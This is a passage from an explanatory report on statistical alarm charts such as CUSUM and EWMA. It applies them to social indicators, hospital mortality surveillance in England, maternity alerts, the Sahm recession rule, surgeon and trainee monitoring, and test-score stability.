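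An annual indicator may have only 30 readings over its lifetime. Factories face a similar limit in short production runs, and *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) examines a CUSUM for a run of 30 inspections. The chart is designed to average 30 inspections before it signals or the run ends. With 25 baseline samples, the actual average was between about 24 and 31. If false alarms come at a constant rate, a fall in the average from 30 to 24 raises the chance of a false alarm during the run from about 6% to about 40%.

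### Charts that start without a baseline

Douglas Hawkins proposed self-starting charts in 1987 for processes with little history. The chart compares each reading with the average and standard deviation of all the readings before it, then adds the new reading to the baseline. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, give the formula. If x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the first n − 1 readings, the chart calculates

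T = √((n − 1)/n) × (xₙ − x̄)/s,

which follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. It then converts T to the normal value with the same cumulative probability. The converted values are independent and exactly standard normal, however short the history, so the office can put them into an ordinary CUSUM with the usual limits.

In the fourteen polls on distrust, the first six readings can serve as the warm-up. Reading 7 was 1.4 standard deviations above the known baseline. Compared with the six readings before it, it converts to 1.6, because those six varied little. Later readings convert to lower values as the change raises the baseline. By reading 14, the average of the earlier polls has risen from 60% to 61.2%, and the self-starting CUSUM stands at 2.8, below its limit of 5. With the known baseline, the total was 5.2 and the chart signalled.

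A self-starting chart therefore works best if the indicator is stable for a long time before it changes. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls this stable period the chart's "learning time". If a drift is present from the first reading, the average of all past readings follows it at half speed, so each new reading differs from the baseline by only half the total change. For the drift of 0.02 from the last section, this lengthens the delay, ignoring noise, from 41 readings to about 65. Unlike a baseline made only of recent readings, the average of all past readings doesn't hide a steady drift forever.

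Undetected changes also cause false alarms later, after the indicator has returned to normal. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated charts that started from five samples and kept updating their limits through occasional small shifts. False alarms were twice as common as intended for the CUSUM and 3.4 times as common for the EWMA. The rates were close to the target when the charts started from 200 samples, or when staff could identify and remove the affected readings. For public trust, nobody can say for certain which months were abnormal, so a longer initial baseline is the more realistic protection. Does and colleagues describe another remedy, by Capizzi and Masarotto, which adds readings to the baseline only after a delay so the chart has time to signal first.

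Statisticians disagree about how far self-starting charts solve the baseline problem. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer found that the true ARL0 varied a lot with the first few readings. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires a fresh warm-up after every signal, and that the long-run average is then exactly right. Their mathematics is correct, but the long-run average is a poor guide for an office that will run one chart for decades and see perhaps two or three signals. If the warm-up took 20 annual readings, the office would also have no alarm for 20 years after each signal.

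*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes recent charts that combine a short series with historical information. An office might use similar surveys in other countries as that information, but the result would then depend on how similar those countries are.

### When readings resemble their predecessors

Public opinion usually carries over from one month to the next. Xie and colleagues give social networks as an example, where people's behaviour depends on their own past and on their friends. The simplest model of such autocorrelation is a first-order autoregressive process, in which each reading's distance from the average is a fraction φ of the previous distance plus fresh noise:

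zᵢ = φzᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ.

Readings j months apart then have a correlation of φ to the power j. In an average of many readings, these correlations add to the variance, which is larger than for independent readings by a factor of

1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = 1 + 2φ/(1 − φ) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

This is 3 for φ = 0.5 and 9 for φ = 0.8. Ninety readings with φ = 0.8 therefore give about as precise an estimate of the average as ten independent ones. Polling more often helps less than it seems to, because readings taken closer together are usually more strongly correlated.

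A CUSUM or EWMA chart that doesn't account for autocorrelation will give false alarms on ordinary runs of high or low readings. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a two-sided CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 465 readings if they are independent. By a rough calculation, an autocorrelation of φ = 0.5 reduces that to about every 50 readings. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites several case studies in which charts designed for independent data gave "seriously misleading conclusions" on autocorrelated data.

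For an EWMA, the effect on the spread is easy to calculate exactly. Its variance grows by a factor of

(1 + φ(1 − λ))/(1 − φ(1 − λ)).

With λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 1.53 times what the chart assumes. Even with no real change, the average would fall outside the usual limits in about 6% of months, compared with 0.4% for independent readings. One remedy is to widen the limits by the same factor, which moves the upper limit for distrust from 61.9% to 62.9% and keeps the chart in familiar units.

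### Charting forecast errors

The other common remedy is to forecast each reading from the previous one and chart the errors. If the model is right, the errors eᵢ = zᵢ − φzᵢ₋₁ are independent, so the usual limits apply. But the forecasts adapt to a change in level. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) shows that after a step of δ, only the first error contains the full shift. The next forecast includes a fraction φ of it, so every later error averages (1 − φ)δ.

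The errors also have a smaller standard deviation than the readings, √(1 − φ²), which makes up for part of the loss. In standard deviations of an error, the lasting shift is

δ(1 − φ)/√(1 − φ²) = δ√((1 − φ)/(1 + φ)).

The information per reading depends on the square of the shift, so it falls by a factor of 3 for φ = 0.5 and 9 for φ = 0.8. The delay grows by the same factors under the delay law when false alarms are very rare, and by less at ordinary false-alarm rates. The last column of the table below gives the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation for a one-sided CUSUM of forecast errors with ARL0 = 500. These values use Siegmund's approximation and ignore the larger first error.

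| φ | Variance of a long average | Months an uncorrected EWMA is outside its limits | Lasting shift in forecast errors | CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | 0.4% | 1 | 9 readings |
| 0.5 | × 3 | 6% | 0.58 | 21 readings |
| 0.8 | × 9 | 18% | 0.33 | 45 readings |

A more sophisticated chart can't remove much of this delay, because the readings contain less information about their average. Polunchenko and Raghavan point out that if only the constant term in the model changes, charting the errors is equivalent to detecting a change in independent readings, for which the CUSUM is optimal. Larsen and colleagues' chart tests every possible start date within a moving window and uses the larger first error. When both were well tuned, it detected shifts about as well as a CUSUM of forecast errors but was more likely to date the change correctly.

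All of this requires an estimate of φ, which is poor when the history is short. With 20 readings and a true φ of 0.5, the usual estimate averages only about 0.38, so the office would expect the variance to grow by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3. Autocorrelation also makes the baseline average less certain, raising its typical error after 20 readings from 0.22 to 0.37 standard deviations. Does and colleagues noted in 2020 that there was little research on guaranteeing a false alarm rate for autocorrelated data with an estimated baseline, which is the usual situation for a social indicator.

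As φ approaches 1, the series becomes a random walk, in which each reading is the previous one plus a random change. The series then has no average to return to. If trust typically moves randomly by half a point a month, it will typically be about five points from its starting level after 100 months, and it will keep wandering. A chart with a fixed baseline will eventually signal, but the signal doesn't mark a departure from normal because the series had no normal level.

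The office can still chart the monthly changes to look for a steady trend, but a decline of half a point a year shifts their mean by only 0.08 standard deviations, which is too small for any choice of settings to help much at ARL0 = 500. Twenty readings are also too few to distinguish a random walk from φ = 0.9. In such cases it may be better to decide what level of trust would be unacceptable and watch for that level, without claiming to detect a change in the underlying process.

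### When the measurement changes

Survey results can also shift because the way opinion is measured changes. People may answer a sensitive question differently on a website than to an interviewer, and a small change in wording can move the result by several points. If a switch to web surveys raised reported distrust by two points, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would signal after about ten months, even if public opinion had not changed.

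Falling response rates are harder to notice because they change the sample gradually. Suppose 40% of people trust the government, and the survey's response rate is 50% both among them and among everyone else. Over some years, the rate falls to 30% among people who trust the government and 25% among the rest. If actual trust stayed at 40%, the survey would now report 44%. If actual trust fell by four points, the survey would report about 40%, so the fall would hardly show. Weighting the sample by age or education corrects this only as far as those traits explain who stopped answering.

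Revisions change readings after the office has charted them. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June, a combined reduction of 258,000 jobs. A chart of the first estimates would have shown two fairly ordinary months. The bureau routinely revises the estimates from its monthly survey of employers as late replies arrive and as it recalculates the seasonal adjustment.

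After a revision, the office should recalculate the CUSUM from the corrected history and keep a record of what the chart showed before the revision. It should compare first estimates with a baseline of earlier first estimates. If first estimates tend to be too high, comparing them with a baseline of fully revised figures will produce a false rise or hide a fall.

An office that plans to change its method has to run the old and new versions side by side for longer than it may expect. With 600 people in each version, the monthly difference between the two has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. After a year of overlap, the estimated effect of the new method still has a standard error of 0.8 points, nearly as large as the one-point fall the office wants to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.45 points, the same as that of a 20-month baseline, would take 40 months of overlap, or about ten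 months with 2,400 people in each version.

Detecting unplanned changes in measurement calls for a chart of the measuring instrument itself. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, describe how factories do this with calibration and with check standards, which are reference objects that staff measure repeatedly to see if the instrument has drifted. They stress that repeating a measurement can't reveal an error that all the repetitions share. Similarly, a larger survey sample doesn't correct a biased question.

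A survey could use a question with a known answer as its check standard, such as whether the respondent holds a driving licence. If the survey's figure moves away from the licensing agency's records while reported trust is changing, the sample has probably changed. The office can also chart the response rate and the share of people who answer "don't know". None of these checks proves that the trust question still measures the same thing, because people may start to understand "government" differently while the rest of the survey stays accurate.

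### Weaker assumptions and their cost

Some newer charts keep their false alarm rate without assuming a normal distribution. Gandy and Kvaløy tested their method on strongly skewed data. It missed the false alarm target when it assumed a normal distribution, but did well when it drew its artificial baselines directly from 500 past readings.

A sequential rank CUSUM replaces each reading with its rank among all the readings so far. If the readings are independent and nothing has changed, the tenth reading is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, whatever the distribution. Lombard and Hawkins note that such charts need no estimated parameters and can use the same limits for every indicator. With a long history and normally distributed data, ranks keep about 95% of the information about a small shift, so detection takes only about 5% longer. With occasional wild values, rank charts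 can be faster than an ordinary CUSUM. But they compare each reading with all past readings, including any that have already drifted, so they absorb an early drift much as a self-starting chart does.

*Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) proposes a self-starting chart for detecting changes anywhere in the distribution. Such a chart could detect polarisation even if the average stayed the same.

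E-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo developed, give a guarantee that holds for a whole class of distributions and doesn't depend on large samples. One version updates a total by

Rᵢ = (1 + Rᵢ₋₁) × Lᵢ, starting from R₀ = 0,

where L is a score that can't be negative and averages at most 1, given all earlier readings, as long as nothing has changed. The total then grows by at most one per reading on average. If the chart signals when R reaches 500, false alarms must be at least 500 readings apart on average.

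The added delay depends on how much the office is willing to assume. For distrust with a baseline of 60%, the month's share divided by 0.6 is a valid score, assuming only that the expected share never exceeds 60% while the indicator is in control. But after a rise to 62%, the score averages only 1.03, and the chart would take about 88 months to signal, compared with nine for a CUSUM that assumes normally distributed readings.

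The office can detect a change much faster by scoring individual answers. It keeps a running product, which it multiplies by 0.62/0.60 for each person who distrusts the government and by 0.38/0.40 for each person who doesn't. If each respondent has at most a 60% chance of expressing distrust, regardless of earlier answers, the guarantee still holds and the delay falls to roughly ten months. Autocorrelation breaks that condition, because after a month of high distrust the chance for the next respondent may be above 60% even if the long-run average hasn't changed.

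## How hospitals and economic policy have used such alarms

Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have run monthly CUSUM charts on deaths in almost all of England's acute hospital trusts, which are public bodies that each run one or more hospitals. Their published results show how people respond to signals and how often those signals reflect a real problem. The Sahm rule, a recession alarm based on US unemployment, is simpler and is designed to detect faster changes.

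### From Bristol to Stafford

The hospital monitoring system began with a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In 1999 the inquiry commissioned the Imperial team to analyse the results of the surgery. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team confirmed serious concerns about the surgery and showed that routine administrative records could reveal such problems. Hospitals already kept these records for every admission, so monitoring needed no new data collection.

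The team later tested CUSUM charts for the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients. The company Dr Foster then sold hospitals a monitoring tool based on the method. The researchers noticed that some alerts concerned trusts without access to the tool, so in 2007 they began writing to every trust with a strong signal, according to Imperial College London. The letters cover 122 diagnoses and procedures. Each has its own chart in each trust, because a hospital's total can hide a problem in one specialty.

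Stafford Hospital had six alerts for different conditions and procedures within eight months. The alerts helped to trigger an inspection that found "appalling" failures of emergency care, and a public inquiry followed. The system allows about one false alarm per trust every eight years, so six alerts in eight months were very unlikely to be chance, although a coding fault across the whole hospital could also have produced them. Imperial College London acknowledges that patients' relatives were campaigning locally at the same time, so the charts were not the only warning.

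### Scoring each patient against a predicted risk

A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths even if its care is excellent. Risk adjustment corrects for this by comparing each patient's outcome with their predicted chance of dying. Imperial's model predicts this chance from the patient's age, sex, diagnosis, other illnesses, neighbourhood deprivation and previous emergency admissions, and from whether the admission was planned.

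The chart is the CUSUM for yes/no outcomes described earlier, with a separate baseline for each patient. If p is the predicted risk and the chart is looking for an increase in the odds of death by a factor of R, Steiner and Woodall give the scores as

- log[R/(1 − p + Rp)] for a death, and
- log[1/(1 − p + Rp)] for a survival.

A common choice is R = 2, which gives these values:

| Predicted risk | Score for a death | Score for a survival |
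|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.68 | −0.01 |
| 10% | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| 50% | +0.29 | −0.41 |

When a patient with a 1% risk of death dies, the total rises more than twice as much as when a patient with a 50% risk dies. When a patient with a 50% risk survives, the total falls about 40 times as much as when a patient with a 1% risk survives.

The model can adjust only for what the records contain, and they don't show how severe a patient's disease was. Sometimes they contain almost nothing useful. Sibanda and Sibanda tried to build a risk model for their chart of newborns' Apgar scores and found that only one factor mattered, whether the mother had given birth before. The model fitted so poorly that they dropped it and charted the two groups of mothers separately.

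Predictions also go out of date as treatment improves. Hospital death rates in England were falling, so Imperial refitted its model every year to the latest ten years of data. Otherwise a mediocre hospital would have looked better and better against old predictions. But refitting moves the baseline, so if care slowly got worse in every hospital, the charts would flag only those getting worse faster than the rest.

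### What happened after 255 alerts

Imperial sets each chart to have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. The developers chose such a strict limit because they feared that frequent false alarms would make hospitals trust the system less. Even so, there are about 16,500 charts (122 for each of 135 trusts), which should give 16 or 17 false alarms a year.

Between January 2011 and November 2013 the charts generated 255 alerts. Cecil and colleagues estimate that up to 49 of them, or 19%, may have been due to chance. The real share could be higher, because the estimate assumes that every trust has the same underlying mortality. If a trust's underlying mortality is slightly above average, a smaller chance rise in deaths is enough to cross the limit.

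The Imperial team reviewed each alert and sent 203 to trusts. It withheld the rest because they involved fewer than five expected deaths or repeated an alert from the previous nine months. The study analysed 172 of the alerts sent, leaving out further repeats and hospitals without enough follow-up. In the year before an alert, the relative risk (actual deaths divided by predicted deaths) rose by about 5% a month. In the nine months after the alert, the relative risk fell by 61%, and it reached the expected level within 18 months.

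The study's monthly averages show a smaller fall:

| Period | Actual deaths | Predicted deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 months of the year before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Last 3 months, up to the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Months 1–3 after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Months 7–9 after | 2.37 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| Months 10–12 after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

A drop from 1.89 to 1.14 is about 40%. The 61% appears to be the drop from the level the risk would have reached if the 5% monthly rise had continued for another nine months.

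Most of the fall in the ratio came too early for the letters to have caused it. Hospitals typically received their letter three months after the signal, and by then the ratio had dropped from 1.89 to 1.29. Some hospitals may have been watching their own figures and acted before the letter came, which fits what the researchers heard when they visited a sample of them.

The other explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a hospital expects six deaths from some condition every three months, and its care never changes. In about 4% of quarters it will have eleven or more deaths by chance, and those quarters will average nearly twelve. The quarters that follow them will average six, about half as many. Because alerts select hospitals that have just had a bad run, some fall afterwards is almost guaranteed. The same selection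 accounts for part of the rise before the alert.

If all the alerts had been due to chance, regression to the mean should have brought the ratio back to about 1 straight away. It was still 1.21 seven to nine months later, which suggests that many of these hospitals did have more deaths than the model predicted, because of either poor care or something missing from the model.

Cecil and colleagues do not claim that the alerts caused the fall in deaths. They had no comparison group, and they note that other attempts to reduce hospital deaths have rarely achieved such a large fall. Leaving out repeat alerts may also have exaggerated the fall, since hospitals with a persistent problem are the most likely to trigger another alert.

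### From signal to closed case

The letter goes to the trust's chief executive, with a copy to the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC). It includes the chart, the numbers of actual and expected deaths, and the probability that the alert arose by chance. It also lists possible causes, including random variation, coding errors and an unusual mix of patients, but does not identify the actual cause.

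Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts from April 2007 to October 2016, of which Imperial sent 654. The median time from the signal to the letter was 15 weeks. The regulator's analysts took about another six weeks to report on the alert, and the median case closed 23 weeks after the letter. The process therefore took about nine months from signal to closure, not counting the time the chart took to detect the problem. Where care is deteriorating quickly, faster data and paperwork might save more time than a better chart.

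The researchers also examined the regulator's files on 204 alerts. The CQC pursued 154 of them, and the trusts usually responded by reviewing patients' notes, typically for 24 patients. The trusts found care that could be improved in 69% of the pursued cases, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes.

The 69% is weaker evidence for the charts than it looks. Reviewers who know about an alarm expect to find faults, and a careful reading of two dozen sets of notes would probably find some in most hospitals. The researchers suggest comparing these notes with notes from hospitals that had no alert, but nobody had done so.

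A second alert for the same condition within a year is less likely to be due to chance, yet the CQC pursued only 44% of these repeat alerts, compared with 79% of the others. Trusts with repeat alerts also reported care problems less often, in 52% of cases compared with 75%. These percentages are based on small numbers. The CQC may have thought its earlier inquiry was enough, but a persistent problem would also cause repeat alerts.

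In *Regulator publishes closed mortality outlier alerts for the first time*, the regulator CQC said it would publish alerts only after closing each case and establishing why the alert arose. This protects hospitals from headlines about false alarms, but patients learn of a real problem months late.

It is unclear how active the system is today. In undated statements, Imperial lists the project as running from 2007 to the present and describes the alerts as part of the CQC's inspection regime. The detailed count ends in 2016. In November 2025, Carruthers, Cobb and Rea told the board of Oxford's hospital trust that neither the CQC nor NHS Digital had reported any mortality outliers there between April and June (*Learning From Deaths Report*, 2025). Their report doesn't mention letters from Imperial. In December 2025, Telstra Health sold the Dr Foster company to a firm led by a former health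 secretary (Telstra Health, 2025).

### Would a chart have caught Shipman?

Harold Shipman practised near Manchester until his arrest in 1998. To see whether monitoring could have exposed him sooner, the Imperial researchers applied CUSUM charts to past death records from family doctors' practices. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, the charts for 12 of 1,009 doctors crossed the limit between 1993 and 1999. Shipman's was one of them, and it would have signalled about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. If those concerns were the ones another local doctor took to the coroner in March 1998, the signal would have come in the autumn of 1996.

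The other eleven doctors had higher death rates among their patients because they worked in areas with more care homes for the elderly than average. Guthrie, Love and Kaye (2008) give a larger figure for the same research, saying that 3.3% of doctors were flagged. The difference may come from where the researchers set the limit. Shipman was not the most extreme case, although he murdered at least 142 people in the period. Investigation of the other flagged doctors found no cause for concern.

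England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If charts had signalled for 12 in every 1,009 of them, a national system would have flagged about 320 doctors over seven years, or about 890 at the higher rate, and nearly all would have been innocent. A chart could therefore have drawn attention to the death rate among Shipman's patients, but someone would then have had to examine the individual deaths to discover the murders. When the study came out, Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) reported the researchers' warning that such a system would also need better data.

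Guthrie and colleagues also report that, in their simulations, the charts could reliably detect a doctor who killed ten patients a year only after seven years of monitoring, by which time about 70 people would be dead. Each doctor has so few patients that even ten murders a year can be hard to distinguish from chance variation in deaths for years.

### A lower limit for maternity units

In late 2025 NHS England introduced a CUSUM alarm for maternity units called the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS). It counts stillbirths and newborn deaths among full-term babies and compares them with the national rate. MOSS is better suited to detecting sudden failures than slow decline. NHS England's *Annex 4* sets the chart to detect a doubling of the rate. Its formula gives an allowance of 1.44 times the expected number of deaths, so the chart would rarely signal for a unit where deaths rose by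 30% and stayed there. The baseline also moves, because NHS England calculates the national rate over a rolling three years.

MOSS allows far more false alarms than the Imperial letters do. Its amber limit has an ARL0 of 20 and its red limit an ARL0 of 100. If each reading covers a month, as the published chart suggests, a unit whose care has not changed has roughly a 45% chance of an amber signal in a year and an 11% chance of a red one. Imperial allows a 0.1% chance of a false alarm for each chart.

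NHS England tells staff that after a red signal there is a 99% chance that the increase is real, but an ARL0 of 100 doesn't imply that. Suppose there are 100 units and the true death rate doubles at two of them each year. The other units would produce about 12 false red signals a year, so even if the chart caught both real increases, six out of seven red signals would be false.

The low limit can still make sense, because the first response is quick and needs few resources. The unit's own leaders (the heads of obstetrics, newborn care, midwifery and operations) carry out a safety check on the labour ward. A named executive must approve it within eight working days, and after a red signal someone from outside the trust has to challenge the findings first. The unit has to rehearse the check at least once a year. If the check finds a safety problem, the board discusses the problem at its next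 public meeting. After a red signal the chart returns to zero, but NHS England's *Annex 3* (2025) warns that the reset doesn't mean the problem is solved.

There is still little evidence that MOSS works. According to Digital Health's *NHS maternity dashboard launched to prevent tragedies*, a retrospective analysis showed that it would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, all of which had serious failures. But a unit with no failures has about a 70% chance of at least one red signal in ten years. It would be more useful to know how much earlier and more often the four signalled than ordinary units.

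### The Sahm rule

In 2019, Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed a recession alarm that compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest such average in the previous twelve months. If the latest average is higher by at least half a percentage point, the rule signals that a recession has begun. The rule applies a fixed threshold to a lightly smoothed indicator, measured against a moving baseline.

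In past data, the Sahm rule signalled in all seven US recessions from 1973 to 2020 and gave no false alarms in between. It is also fast. It passed its threshold in the first half of 2008, whereas the committee that officially dates US recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. But seven recessions are a small sample, and Sahm chose the threshold after six of them had happened.

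In July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3%. The three-month average was 4.13%, which was 0.53 points above its low of 3.60% a year before, so the rule signalled. No recession followed, and the economy grew at an annual rate of about 3% in the third quarter. Unemployment was back at 4.1% by September. Sahm had doubted the signal from the start, arguing that part of the rise came from more people looking for work, including recent immigrants, rather than layoffs. A hospital statistician would call this a change in case mix, and the rule does not adjust for it. The difference also exceeded the rule's 0.5-point threshold by only 0.03 points, well within the survey's sampling error.

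The moving baseline then helped end the signal. The three-month average stayed at 4.2% between August and September, but the difference shrank from 0.57 to 0.50 points because the lowest months of 2023 had dropped out of the comparison. The difference fell to 0.43 points in October.

Like other moving baselines, this one hides slow change. The rule signals a steady rise only if the rise is at least half a percentage point a year, so unemployment could rise by 0.4 points a year, from 4% to 8% in a decade, without a signal.

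Sahm intended the signal to trigger automatic payments to households, so that help would not have to wait for Congress, but Congress never adopted the plan. In 2024 her proposal would have sent out about 0.7% of GDP, roughly $200 billion, during an expansion. After a false alarm from Imperial, a hospital spends some weeks reading case notes. An alarm that triggers payments without anyone checking it needs a much lower false alarm rate, or a second indicator that must also signal.

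### Coding errors and changed records

Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data first, which proved sensible in the hospital cases. Trusts found coding problems in half of the alerts the CQC pursued. Coding was the only problem in 14% of alerts, but 36% had faults in both coding and care, so an investigator who stopped at the first data error would have missed many of the failings. Managers at Stafford had blamed poor coding for their high death rates, but the public inquiry there concluded that this explanation "offers little reassurance that there is no matter of concern".

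Risk adjustment also lets hospitals improve their figures without improving their care. Suppose 15 of 100 patients die and the records imply a risk of 10% each. With R = 2, their scores add 0.9 to the total. If the hospital records more of the patients' other illnesses and the predicted risk rises to 12%, the same outcomes lower the total by 0.9. The chart looks the same whether the hospital has corrected careless coding or exaggerated how ill its patients are.

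Hospitals have good reasons to care about how they record patients' conditions. medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register* reproduces a case study from Lancashire Teaching Hospitals in which better documentation of complex conditions around birth reduced mortality ratios and increased the trust's income. Cecil and colleagues found that most trusts changed some of their data after alerts for heart attacks and sepsis. But these changes raised relative risk by 1% to 5%, so recoding can't explain the fall in deaths after those alerts.

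The CQC requires yearly audits of hospitals' data, which limits manipulation. MOSS also makes manipulation harder by counting only deaths of full-term babies, which leave staff little to interpret, and NHS England asks trusts to let staff share information without fear of blame. US unemployment figures come from a statistical agency that isn't judged by them, but politicians are judged by them. President Trump dismissed the agency's head in August 2025, on the day of a large downward revision to job growth.

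An office that relies on risk adjustment could also chart the average predicted risk. If it jumps soon after an alarm while patients' ages and the share of emergency admissions stay the same, the most likely cause is a change in recording. An outside auditor should then compare the new codes with the patients' notes.

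## Charting human skill

A chart of human skill needs frequent readings that stay comparable over the years and measure what people can do without AI. The quality of work done with AI is a poor substitute because it also depends on the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they used AI, and in 39.5% while AI software marked suspicious spots on the screen. The rate was 36.3% after they went back to working without AI, but most of the rise from 31.9% occurred because the doctors with the highest rates did more of the examinations. After adjusting for who did each examination, the doctors were about as likely to find a polyp as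 before they used AI. A chart of their output would have shown a clear improvement during the AI period, even though their unassisted skill had hardly changed.

### Surgeons

Surgery produces frequent readings, since every operation has an outcome. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, built charts from past records for 45 surgeons at four university hospitals in Lyon, who performed 10,974 operations in 14 months. About 19% of patients died or had another major adverse event, such as an unplanned second operation. Each surgeon had two CUSUMs adjusted for patients' risk, one tuned to detect a doubling of the adverse event rate and the other a halving.

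Surgeons may find a CUSUM hard to read, so the researchers drew a simpler line showing actual minus expected events and coloured the part between the CUSUM's last zero and its signal. The line's rise over that stretch estimates how many events the surgeon might have avoided. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* reports a similar difficulty with CUSUMs and prefers EWMA charts for giving doctors feedback on unnecessary scans.

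These charts detect large changes quickly but small ones slowly. If the adverse event rate doubled from 19%, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 1,000 operations would signal after about 36 operations. If the rate rose by only a fifth, to 23%, a chart tuned to that rise would take about 250 operations, slightly more than the average Lyon surgeon performed in the 14 months. Steiner and Woodall also found slow detection when they simulated a rise in the death rate from 10% to 12.5%. A hundred patients after the rise, only 12% of the CUSUMs were over their limit. Tuning the chart to the smaller rise increased this to 15%.

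Surgical outcomes also depend on anaesthetists, nurses and equipment. A surgeon's skill could decline while better care on the ward kept complications constant.

### Trainees

Supervisors of trainees want to know when performance has become good enough. A learning-curve CUSUM starts from the assumption that the trainee is not yet competent. Each success raises the total, each failure lowers it, and a signal means that the trainee has reached the required standard. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* applies this method to doctors learning to collect eggs for fertility treatment. If p₀ is the acceptable failure rate and d is the excess that would make performance unacceptable, the scores are

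- log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₀ − d)) for a success, and
- log(p₀/(p₀ + d)) for a failure.

If a failure rate of 40% is acceptable and 60% is not, each success adds 0.41 to the score and each failure subtracts 0.41. With a limit of 2 and a restart at zero, the trainee needs five more successes than failures since the last restart. A trainee who fails 40% of the time passes after about 16 procedures on average, and one who fails 60% of the time also passes eventually, after about 74. A false alarm means certifying someone who isn't ready, so supervisors need a higher limit or a cap on the number of attempts.

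A trainee can become competent at closely related tasks at different times. *Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training* reports that, in scans for endometriosis, the chart signalled competence after 20 examinations for one kind of ovarian cyst and after 44 for nodules on the ligaments behind the womb. A single chart for overall ultrasound skill would have hidden this difference, and it could also hide the loss of one skill among several.

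*Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill*, on veterinary students, suggests switching to an ordinary CUSUM once a student is proficient, to check that the skill lasts. This would suit an office worried about deskilling, but the baseline shouldn't come from the procedures that earned the certificate. Those are likely to include a lucky run, so later performance would look like a decline even if the skill had stayed the same. Setting the baseline from new readings taken after certification avoids this.

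### Test scores

Test publishers chart average scores mainly to check that a given score still means the same thing. In *Monitoring Scale Scores over Time via Quality Control Charts* (2013), Lee and von Davier combine control charts with time-series methods, using data based on 71 administrations of a large language test. Analysts must first remove seasonal swings, because different people take such tests at different times of year. In *Harmonic Regression and Scale Stability* (2013), Lee and Haberman do this by fitting regular waves to the scores, a method that works even with a short history and unevenly spaced test dates.

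One of Lee and von Davier's methods splits the series at every possible date, compares the averages before and after, and takes the largest difference relative to the noise. *Some Remarks on Applications of Tests for Detecting a Change Point* (Sinharay, 2017) applies this method to the yearly averages of the SAT reading test, which many American students take for university admission. With 16 readings from 2000 to 2015, the largest difference must exceed 3.34 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2.1 if the date were known in advance. The largest difference was 7.65, with a change in 2006.

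Changes to the test probably caused at least part of the fall in scores. In 2005 the SAT dropped its analogy questions and added a writing section. The College Board, which owns the SAT, attributed some of the fall to fewer students retaking the longer test. A chart of these averages would have shown a real change in scores, but it couldn't have shown that students read less well.

Sinharay analysed the whole series at once, which requires different limits from a chart checked after each reading. For 50 readings and a 5% error rate, the limit is 3.16 for a single look back and 2.35 for continual monitoring. The monitoring limit is lower because its error rate is the chance of a false alarm at each new reading. Sinharay argues that Lee and von Davier should have used the higher limits, since they were also analysing past data.

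People can take the Duolingo English Test online at any time, so it produces new scores every day. *Maintaining and monitoring quality of a continuously administered digital assessment* (2022) describes how the test's staff predict each day's average score from the test-takers' gender, native language and reasons for taking the test. The system compares the prediction error with its average over the previous 30 days and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 2.5 standard deviations. Unusually high scores triggered one alarm in late October. Staff suspected that stronger candidates were taking the test before a university deadline on 1 November. They found a similar rise the year before, more applicants among the test-takers, and a return to normal after the deadline.

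This system suits sudden problems such as leaked questions, but its moving baseline would hide a gradual loss of skill. If the average fell each day by 0.01 of a daily reading's standard deviation, it would stay about 0.16 standard deviations below the 30-day average, far inside the limit. After a year the total loss would be 3.65 standard deviations.

### The colonoscopy study

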